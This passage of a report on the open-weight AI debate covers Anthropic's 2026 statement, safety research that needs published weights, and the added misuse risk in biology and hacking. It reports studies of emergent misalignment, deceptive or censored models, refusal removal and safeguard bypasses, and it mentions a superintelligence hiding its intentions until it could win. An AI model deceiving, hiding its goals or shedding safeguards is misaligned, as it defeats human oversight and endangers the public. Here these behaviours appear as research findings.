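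On human misuse, he argues that governments resist preparing for a predicted disaster but react strongly, even excessively, after a small one. He therefore thinks safety advocates should save their influence for dangers that won't cause a small disaster first. He counts superintelligent AI among these because it would hide its intentions until it could win. Criminals, he expects, would use open models for hacking without waiting, cause billions of dollars in damage, and provoke a ban without any help from safety advocates.

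He extended this to biological weapons with less confidence. Most of the bioterrorist incidents he looked at had killed nobody. He argued that AI would make such attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times deadlier, and that an anthrax mailing that killed two people instead of one would be enough to make governments act. He admitted that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that the first one might come too late to serve as a warning.

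The typical attack is also a poor guide to the average harm, because Greenblatt estimates that nearly all the deaths would come from a pandemic that probably won't happen in any given year. The biggest problem for Alexander is that a ban would not recall weights that are already public. If the first serious attack used an only slightly dangerous model, a ban would still come in time to prevent worse attacks. But if developers had already published a much stronger model by then, attackers would still have it.

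The six-month lead is uncertain too. Alexander wrote that it had held for several years, but in March 2024 MIRI estimated it at about two years by comparing the dates of GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open-weight model of similar ability. Scher and colleagues thought the leading Chinese company could catch up with the United States in about six months. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, so this estimate is closer to Alexander's figure than to MIRI's. If the lead has shrunk from two years to six months, it could shrink further, which would give Alexander's plan less time to work.

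Alexander is right that the organisations in the table have other priorities. MIRI and PauseAI want to stop dangerous training by anyone, including OpenAI. But "neutral" is the wrong word for several of them, because MIRI's 2024 answer, the GovAI paper and *Superintelligence Strategy* all contain direct demands about publishing weights. These demands apply only to models above some level of danger, and MIRI was answering a government request about open weights rather than starting a campaign. It is harder to tell whether most organisations are neutral, because the table leaves out any that have published nothing on the subject.

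Alexander thinks safety advocates may support a good policy that does "incidental damage" to open weights, provided they admit the damage and don't treat it as an advantage. MIRI's treaty fits this description in EleutherAI's case, because its limits apply to all developers. The damage to Nous is harder to call incidental, because the treaty names decentralised training as something to restrict.

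He also thinks that without open weights, people would lose the only way to own an AI outright instead of using it on a company's terms. He compared owning one to being a free farmer and using a company's to being a serf. This is one reason he would give supporters of open weights a chance to prove him wrong.

### Anthropic's statement of July 2026

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial stake in the debate. It came under pressure in July 2026 after Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, approached the performance of the best American ones. US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and much of the industry signed the July letter in response, but Anthropic did not. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, David Sacks, who advises the White House on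 AI, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered on 27 July in a statement on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for war or repression. He argued that a ban on open weights would not prevent this, because the government could use a model it never published. He also feared cyberattacks and biological attacks, which he thought open-weight models might make more likely. But he expected the attackers to be criminals, whom a ban on use by American businesses would not stop. He conceded that such a ban would protect companies like his from competition,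 but denied that this was his aim.

Amodei supported three measures instead:

- The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and should act against smuggling.
- Governments should deter "industrial-scale distillation" of closed models.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass through safety testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

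He agreed with the July letter that open weights widen access to AI and give customers more control. But he disputed its claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he expected attackers to benefit more, because an attacker might quickly make a dangerous virus from common materials, while even a fast vaccine programme takes years to protect everyone. He wanted tests to settle such questions, and mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio that might make open-weight models safer.

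Journalists interpreted the statement differently. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) put the two companies on the same side, while The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* stressed his warnings. Both accounts are accurate, since Amodei rejected a ban on all open-weight models but did not say how many of the best ones could pass his tests.

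Critics have reason to see this as restrictive. Alexander noted that Amodei praised only open models without dangerous capabilities, when the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If a closed model failed a mandatory test, its provider could add filters on its servers or screen its customers and try again. A developer who publishes weights can't rely on either, so the model itself would have to be safe. The measures on chips and distillation would slow the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described this as regulating the "chokepoints" that determine how powerful such models can become.

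Anthropic also stands to gain if there are fewer strong open models, because its Claude models would face less competition. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public after reaching a valuation of $965 billion in May. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* found the company's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but warned that restricting access might favour large AI companies. Anthropic's opponents have interests too, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* pointed out that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that needs its chips. But business interests don't fully explain the companies' positions, because Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though they also sell closed models.

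Amodei's safety argument doesn't depend on his company's motives. MIRI, and Seger and colleagues, had already argued that developers can't recall published weights or keep safeguards on them, and the UK AI Security Institute makes the same point in a statement that Anthropic cited. None of these groups sells a competing model. His case against distillation is harder to separate from Anthropic's interests, because preventing distillation would protect the company's product even if every distilled model were harmless.

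## Does public access to weights help safety research?

Greenblatt would tolerate some dangerous releases partly because he expects safety researchers outside the large companies to use them, and EleutherAI published its first models for much the same reason. Few people dispute that some safety work benefits from public weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists safety research among the benefits of open-weight models and greater potential for misuse among the drawbacks. People disagree about how much safety work needs public weights, and about whether releasing them helps developers build stronger systems more than it helps safety research.

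### Which research needs the weights

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), Michaelov, Catherine Arnett of EleutherAI and their colleagues sort research on language models by the access it requires. They accept that a paid interface is enough to show that a model can do something, such as deceive a user, because a single instance proves it. For research on how AI affects people, they recommend studying the products people actually use, which are often closed.

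A provider's interface is less reliable than the weights for measuring how a model usually behaves, because providers change their models. Over three months in 2023, GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores for recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60%. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that promised to keep old versions available. Providers also add hidden instructions, filters and web search, so a researcher can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter.

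Closed services also rarely give the probabilities of words the model did not choose. Suppose a story says that a camper forgot her pillow, so she filled an old sweater with something. With the weights, a researcher can check whether the model assigns a higher probability to "leaves" than to "water", even if it would have written neither.

The table below extends this classification to fine-tuning and studies of training.

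| Research | Through a paid interface | With published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that a model can do something harmful | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring or comparing behaviour | Only if the provider keeps versions fixed and discloses what it adds | Yes |
| Controlled fine-tuning experiments | Partly, if the provider sells fine-tuning | Yes |
| Studying a model's internal activity | No | Usually |
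| Tracing a behaviour to a stage of training | No | Only with saved checkpoints, and often the training data |

### Pythia

EleutherAI built Pythia for the kind of research in the last row. It comes in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, its collection of English text, and once on a version without near-duplicates, which makes 16 models. For each model it published 154 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. One is from before training began, ten are from the first 512 steps, and the rest are from every thousandth step.

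The eight models in each set were trained on the same text in the same order, and EleutherAI provides software that reconstructs the training data for each step. A researcher can therefore compare a small model with a large one, or look up the text a model was trained on between two checkpoints.

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) used the known order of the training data to study memorisation, which matters for privacy because a model may repeat personal details from its training text. They had expected models to memorise more text from late in training, in which case developers could have protected sensitive text by placing it early. They gave a model 32 tokens from a training passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly. The memorised passages were spread evenly over training, so moving sensitive text would not protect it. They still suggested putting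 the most sensitive text first, so that developers could notice any memorisation before training finished.

The checkpoints let researchers repeat part of the training with one change. Biderman and colleagues restarted the training of several models from shortly before the end, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and reduced the models' gender bias. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes a similar experiment on refusals. The researchers took a Pythia model with one billion weights from step 24,000 of its training, then trained one copy on 500 million tokens of ordinary web text and another on 500 million tokens of safety text. They then gave both copies the same further training. On all three tests, the copy trained on safety text lost less of its tendency to refuse.

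Other developers now publish checkpoints too. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) uses checkpoints from OLMo 3, Apertus and SmolLM3 to study when models learn to give in to users. Some models already gave in often during pretraining, the long first stage of training. But checkpoints from before the later stages were of little use for predicting which questions the finished model would give in on.

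### Failures that researchers explained with open weights

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. They found it in GPT-4o, a closed model they fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service, so the discovery did not depend on public weights.

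Explaining the effect did require access to weights. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight Chinese model. Nadaf had the model process the same answer twice, once after text describing the speaker as reckless and once after text describing the speaker as cautious. Since the answer was identical, the difference in the model's internal activity reflected the description of the speaker. This difference was similar across four unrelated topics.

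Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing that pattern from its activity. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. With the pattern added and no fine-tuning, the original model gave misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is good evidence that the fine-tuning draws on something the model had already learned. Removing the pattern also kept the model from learning the narrow task, so it isn't yet a remedy. Nadaf tested only one model, and its answers did not show the contrast between insecure and educational code that Betley and colleagues had found.

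*Position* (2026), a critique of this kind of research, reports that fine-tuning a model on harmless statements of taste made 4.5% to 5.9% of its coherent answers misaligned. Another team had reported a slightly lower rate, 4.0%, for malicious code. Low rates of misalignment may therefore be a side effect of fine-tuning in general. Nadaf's higher rate can't be compared directly with these because it came from different questions and a different judge.

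Open-weight models have also helped researchers study deception. Researchers usually test lie detectors on models trained to lie, but these planted lies may be unusually easy to find. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Chinese Qwen3 models, which often state falsehoods about topics such as the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answer correctly. The study tested two models on 90 questions and checked their answers against more than 1,500 facts.

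Researchers asked a censored model to judge its own answers, and it recognised the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, did about as well with less computation, but they require the weights, while asking a model to judge itself requires only an interface. Several methods made the models more truthful, but none removed all the falsehoods. One of the researchers, Samuel Marks, works at Anthropic, so even people at closed developers find public weights useful.

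Researchers can answer some questions only by training models from scratch. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models misbehave partly because their training data contains so much text about misbehaving AI. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, that differed only in what their training data said about AI. Each model had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of hypothetical situations.

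| Training text | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| About 1% added on AI behaving badly | 51% |
| About 1% added on AI behaving well | 9% |

The added text described situations like those in the test, but stories of good behaviour also cut misaligned choices from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had written no such text. Stories of bad behaviour made no difference on those questions. The test measures what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, which may differ from what an agent does with real tools. Tice and colleagues reused a checkpoint from EleutherAI's Deep Ignorance project for the ordinary-text model. Training each of the other models took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, so public training data and money mattered more for this study than any finished model's weights.

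### Small models and closed laboratories

Most of these experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones, so the results may not hold for larger models. In *Caught in the Act*, for example, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise deceptive arguments. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion weights, but they were right 70–80% of the time on models with more than 7 billion, and more than 90% of the time on versions trained to reason.

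A problem that seems to come from a model's size can have another cause. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) reports that probes that did very well on standard tests often failed when the style of the text changed, and that they seemed to get worse on larger models. After training on more varied text, the probes did almost perfectly at both 4 billion and 27 billion weights. Casademunt and colleagues found that their best methods for making models truthful also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. Small models are therefore useful for developing a method, but researchers still have to test it on a large one.

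The companies that build the largest models have the weights and can do this research themselves. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats a model's owner as the typical investigator with full access. Outsiders need permission, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls their access to the internals of frontier models "highly limited".

The supervised access that MIRI and Seger and colleagues proposed could also change this. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes a version in which outsiders could run any analysis they liked. If companies offered this widely, researchers would need the weights of the newest models much less. This access would probably help established auditors more than someone like Nadaf, who works independently and would have to persuade a company to grant it.

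### Help for developers of stronger models

EleutherAI's work is also useful to people who have no interest in safety. Biderman and colleagues list several models that other developers trained on the Pile, including Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion weights, more than 25 times as many as EleutherAI's largest model. EleutherAI reports over 100 million downloads of its models and more than 200 papers from its research, but neither figure distinguishes safety research from other uses.

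In 2022 an EleutherAI member defended the group in a comment on a LessWrong post by Hobbhahn and Räuker about whether safety work speeds up AI. The member repeated the group's argument that useful alignment research might need large models, and added that EleutherAI's models were too far behind the frontier to advance AI capabilities much. The reply was that anything useful to a safety researcher is also useful to everyone else, which could lead to "accidental acceleration".

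Hobbhahn and Räuker searched by keyword and found 533 papers on AI safety from 2021, against 35,000 to 47,000 on AI as a whole, or a little over 1 in 100. If safety researchers and other AI researchers used public models equally often, nearly all of that use would be unrelated to safety. But a company that already has a better model gains little from an old public one, while an outside researcher may have no other model whose internals they can examine.

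This defence applies better to old models than to tools and methods, which a leading company can use on its own systems. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that closed developers frequently adopt techniques from open-weight models. These include ways of reducing risk, so openness also spreads safety methods to the leading companies.

### An estimate of EleutherAI's impact

In a comment under his 2022 interview with Connor Leahy, Michaël Trazzi tried to estimate the effects of EleutherAI's work numerically. He used a scale on which −1 was the harm he thought OpenAI had done by publishing the GPT-3 paper. For each effect, he gave a range that he was 80% sure contained the true value.

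| Effect | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the Pile | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Interesting researchers in larger models | −0.1 | −0.025 |
| Models that the group might release later | −1 | −0.1 |
| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Interesting machine-learning researchers in alignment | 0.2 | 1 |
| Four of five core members moving to alignment work | 0.25 | 1 |
| Interesting alignment researchers in existing kinds of AI | 0.1 | 0.5 |
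| A place where both groups could talk | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| **Total** | **−1** | **3.275** |

Trazzi added up each column and concluded that EleutherAI had plausibly done more good than harm. He admitted that ranges can't properly be combined this way, since the total would reach −1 only if all eight effects turned out at their worst. Treating the effects as independent gives a range of roughly 0.3 to 2.

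The result depends on the last four effects, which are all about people. Without them, the total is negative across its whole range, from −1.9 to −0.025. GPT-J is the only entry that includes research done with the weights as a benefit, and the middle of its range is slightly below zero. Trazzi's numbers therefore support the case for EleutherAI as a community that drew people into alignment, but not the case for publishing models.

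EleutherAI's influence on machine-learning researchers is hard to separate from its models, because Leahy thought they respected the group for building models itself. If they would not have listened otherwise, the models deserve some of the credit, though building them without publishing might have been enough. Leahy told Trazzi that releasing GPT-J might have been a mistake, but that he didn't think it was, and pointed to interpretability research that had used the model. Trazzi's estimate also predates Pythia, which researchers have used for interpretability far more than he could have known.

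### Evidence that would settle the question

Nobody seems to have counted safety results by the kind of model access they required, but a study of science in general shows one way to start. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) used software to search 21 million articles for the names of language models and to separate the models researchers had used from those they had only mentioned. Of the papers from the first half of 2026 that used a single family of models, 44.0% used an open-weight one. Among papers that used several families, 87.2% included an open-weight one.

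These figures don't show whether researchers needed the weights they used. A researcher may choose Qwen because it is cheap, even though a paid service would have given the same result. To measure need, reviewers would have to read the methods of a sample of safety papers and record the least access each study needed: an interface, supervised access, the weights, or the checkpoints and training data. They would also need to note the model's size and age, and whether anyone later confirmed the result on a frontier model. If most of the important results needed only old or small models, those results would justify releases like Pythia but not the release of each new frontier model.

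Such a count would cover only the benefits. To compare them with the help open releases give the race, researchers would also need to know which open tools and methods the leading companies used and how much time these saved. The companies publish little of this information. Studies so far show that public weights make some safety research possible, but not that they help safety more than they help the race.

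## How much danger does a public release add?

People can also do harm with published weights. The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it, given existing tools and defences.

### A worked example

Expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds and by the damage each success does. In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 people a year try a certain kind of cyberattack, and each success costs the victims $1 million. With only search engines and books, 1% of the attackers succeed. Existing open-weight models have raised this to 3%, and a new one would raise it to 4%.

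| Comparison (all numbers invented) | Yearly harm without the release | Yearly harm with it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model against search engines and books alone | $10m | $40m | $30m |
| New model against existing open-weight models | $30m | $40m | $10m |
| New model, if a rival would publish an equal one after six months | $35m | $40m | $5m |
| New model, if defenders use it too and cut the success rate to 2.5% | $30m | $25m | −$5m |
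| A much stronger future model (20% succeed) against existing open-weight models | $30m | $200m | $170m |

The same new model adds $30 million of harm, adds $10 million, or prevents $5 million, depending on the baseline and on what defenders do with it. A developer and a government could agree on every number in the table and still reach opposite conclusions, because a developer deciding whether to publish this model can ignore the much stronger future model, while a government deciding whether developers may publish whatever they build next has to consider it.

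Comparing each release only with the one before can also hide a large total increase. If five releases in a row each raised the success rate by one percentage point, every release would add $10 million a year, for a total of $50 million a year.

### The 2023 dispute over pandemics

The debate over measuring this danger began with biology. In *Will Releasing the Weights of Future Large Language Models Grant Widespread Access to Pandemic Agents?*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) described a hackathon in which participants posed as people planning a biological attack and asked for help from two copies of Meta's Llama 2, the original and one tuned to remove its refusals. Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing future, more capable models, however well safeguarded, would spread the ability to acquire pandemic viruses.

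Nobody at the hackathon attempted the same task with only a search engine. The exercise could therefore show what a malicious user could get from a model, but not how much this added to what the user could find without it.

A pseudonymous blogger, 1a3orn, made this criticism in *Propaganda or Science*, a review of all the evidence on biological risk that Seger and colleagues cited in their case for keeping some models closed. 1a3orn wanted evidence that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that lack of this information is what stops them from making biological weapons. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb, for example, is probably getting refined uranium, so governments control uranium rather than physics textbooks. If know-how were only 0.1% of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a model that provided it could remove at most 0.1% of the difficulty.

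By these tests, 1a3orn found no good evidence in the citations. The best came from Anthropic, whose experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of its models. Anthropic judged that the models' help to an attacker was probably small but growing, and could become a real danger within two to three years. It did not publish the data behind this judgement. Most of the remaining evidence relied on a single earlier experiment that also had no comparison group. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* noted in November 2023 that a number of AI researchers had shared the review.

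1a3orn also complained that Open Philanthropy had funded almost all the weak papers, and accused it of paying for research that would reach the same conclusion whatever the facts were. But the missing comparison group would be a flaw no matter who funded the research.

The hackathon researchers accepted in reply that their study had no comparison group and so did not show that the open models of 2023 significantly increased the risk. They said their main concern was future models. Seger and colleagues had likewise recommended restrictions on future models rather than existing ones. 1a3orn's review therefore does not refute their forecast about future models, but that forecast has little experimental support.

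1a3orn also wanted policy papers to weigh the benefits of open models, and argued that if these models sped up cures for several cancers, that could outweigh even a hundred attacks like the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. This reasoning is sound for small attacks, but people who worry about open weights mostly fear a pandemic, which could kill millions.

### A framework and a government report

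Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out how to study marginal risk properly. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists their six steps:

1. Specify the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
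4. Present evidence of how much publishing the weights would add.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier work on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little research to say how much risk open models added. They also found that some disagreements arose because researchers had studied different steps and made different assumptions. The hackathon, for instance, specified a threat but did not measure the existing risk.

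The US government reached a similar view in July 2024. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) drew on 332 public comments, including those from Hugging Face and MIRI. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or that they never would be.

NTIA used a strict definition of marginal risk. It counted a danger only if it was greater with open weights than with closed models, did not arise equally from other technology such as search engines, and came from future releases rather than weights already public, which no law can recall. NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another.

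NTIA reported that no model of the time, open or closed, helped with biological and similar weapons more than information on the internet did. It thought future models might, especially if developers trained them on confidential data or they became much better at multi-step reasoning. It also noted that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. It expected the main near-term effect on cyberattacks to be more convincing fraudulent messages, and noted that hackers already had free tools and might not bother to change their methods.

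NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks, prepare to act, and track how long open models take to match closed ones. It admitted that the evidence needed to justify restricting a model may arrive only after its release, because researchers mostly study models that are already available.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A study run in the summer of 2025 included the comparison group that 1a3orn had asked for. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

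The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the separate safety classifiers that providers use to catch dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The models seemed to help more with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, although chance could explain this difference. Participants with models also got further through the procedures, doing better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible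 range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (more than double the chance of success).

Hong and colleagues suggested why models that had done well on written biology tests helped so little in practice. Novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and the models often made mistakes on one of the core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a manual skill is easier to learn by watching someone do it. People who used the models heavily did no better at growing cells than people who used them little.

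The trial was too small to answer its main question because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had planned for (18.8% without models and 40.4% with them). At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out obtaining materials and equipping a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one project. Hong and colleagues warned against treating the result as a worst case, since models and people's skill in using them are improving. The trial also doesn't show how much a model would help a trained biologist.

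The participants used closed models, but the result is also relevant to open ones, because someone running downloaded weights has no provider's classifier to get past either. On Epoch AI's general index of ability, GPT-5 scores 150.0, the highest of the models in the trial, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6. If their abilities in biology are also similar, the trial suggests that public models at this level give novices modest help at most, though it is weaker evidence about more capable models.

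### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), describes a hypothetical attacker with technical experts and millions of dollars of computing power, who could fine-tune a published model but not build one of the same quality.

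They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its other abilities. Then they trained it on biology, with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking exercises.

According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability on the company's own scale. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful extra help to create known biological threats. OpenAI also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

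OpenAI concluded that the answer to both was no. The altered model did worse than o3, an OpenAI model rated below "High", on hacking and on all but one of the company's own biology tests. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might slightly increase biological risk.

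OpenAI did not give the rival open-weight models the same dangerous training, so it probably overstated how far gpt-oss-120b was ahead of them. High scores on written tests also don't guarantee practical help, as the laboratory trial later found. On the other hand, people may find better ways to alter the model, and OpenAI was judging its own product, although SecureBio took part in some of the tests.

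The study is still more informative than a count of how often a model refuses, because it measures what an attacker could do after removing the refusals. But comparing a model with other open-weight models allows the danger to grow through a series of small increases, as with the five releases in the invented example. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools, and that a comparison on the day of release can't determine how much harm later modifications will cause.

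### How far open models trail

OpenAI measured gpt-oss-120b partly against a closed model, so its result depends on the gap between open and closed models. Researchers usually express this gap as a lag, the time since the best closed models were only as good as today's best open ones.

Epoch AI estimated the general lag in May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on an index that combines many tests. It then found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This method favors open models, because one counts as caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of simulated comparisons. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open model to score higher than the closed one, the lag was six months.

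Epoch AI thought even these figures might be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them to the public tests. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, and the index can't include a model that nobody outside the company has tested.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compared models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to defend itself, came out in June 2026. It matched a closed model from February 2026 on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the simulated networks, a lag of four to seven months. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for the open-weight models of 2025.

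The simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there does not guarantee success against a well-protected company. AISI also tested the open-weight models without trying to maximize their performance, so the results probably understate their ability slightly. These models were much cheaper to run than the closed models they matched. A long attack cost about $85 with either closed model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was somewhat weaker.

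| Estimate | Models compared | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| AISI's internal tests | Open-weight releases from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
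| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The October 2026 figure, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, comes from different tests and a newer model than AISI's figure, so it does not show that the gap has widened again. The table has no measurements for biology.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability if closed models have just improved quickly. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that UK AISI had recorded. In July, UK AISI and CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found that Kimi K3, then the newest Chinese contender, was significantly less capable at hacking than the latest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

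### Why a short lag reassures some people and alarms others

People who favour release can point out that an open-weight model offers attackers roughly what closed services offered half a year earlier. If those services led to no disaster, publicly releasing a model with the same abilities may not either. EleutherAI reasoned this way about GPT-3. Holding back one model would also achieve little if another developer would publish an equally capable one a few months later.

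This reasoning works less well when the closed model had effective safeguards, since those safeguards may be why nothing happened. Closed models' safeguards vary widely. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, could not finish its hacking test. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks. But FAR.AI found hundreds of ways to get past the safeguards of two other closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who could already misuse those models gains less from an open one.

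People who worry about release see the same lag as limited time to prepare. Within months, anyone may be able to do whatever the best closed model can do today, without a provider to refuse or watch them. If open-weight models had kept to AISI's lag of four to seven months, one would have matched the closed models of April 2026 between August and November. AISI cautioned that its results could not predict this.

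Supporters compare an open-weight model with earlier closed models, while critics are thinking about today's closed models and the open ones that will follow them.

### Equal tools for defenders, or time to prepare

Supporters of release also argue that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. A security team can use an open-weight model to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems. NTIA thought defenders also need models with offensive abilities to rehearse realistic attacks, but noted that many developers do their most effective defence research internally. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face makes the stronger claim that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more.

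Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated. He said a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences. The same tool may therefore help attackers sooner than defenders, even if both get it on the same day.

When programmers fix a flaw in open-source software, the fix is often public before users receive the update. In an October 2026 test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned fixes to the Firefox web browser into working attacks during this interval, for six releases at about $1,000 each. Attackers have the advantage until developers shorten the interval, which they might do by using the same model to prepare updates faster.

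The main argument on the other side is that developers can't recall weights once they publish them, whereas waiting too long delays the benefits by some months. AISI pointed out that the lag between closed and open models also gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to repair their systems before similar open ones appear.

This time is useful only if defenders get access and use it. Many small organisations may have neither the access nor the staff, and Hugging Face found that closed models can refuse to help with defence.

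Defenders are probably worse off in biology than in hacking because vaccines take so long to make, as Amodei and the Center for AI Safety argued. Someone could reasonably accept Delangue's argument about hacking and still want to withhold a model that gave real help with biological weapons.

### Evidence that could change minds

Evidence of danger should persuade supporters of release if it meets 1a3orn's two tests. A larger laboratory trial with a current open-weight model would meet them if novices with the model completed the whole process far more often than novices with only the internet. For hacking, investigators would have to trace serious attacks to an open-weight model and show that the attackers could not have succeeded with older tools or a closed service. Alexander expects governments to restrict open models after a first serious incident, but unless investigators make this comparison,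 governments could blame a model that made no difference.

People who want restrictions should worry less if a larger trial with much stronger models again found little effect, especially if the trial included obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. They would also have reason to worry less if most organisations repaired their systems within the lag, or if developers found safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

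Such evidence takes time to produce. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. By then, a new open-weight model could have caught up with the closed models they had tested. Researchers who want to warn the public before that happens would have to start when a closed model comes out and report within weeks.

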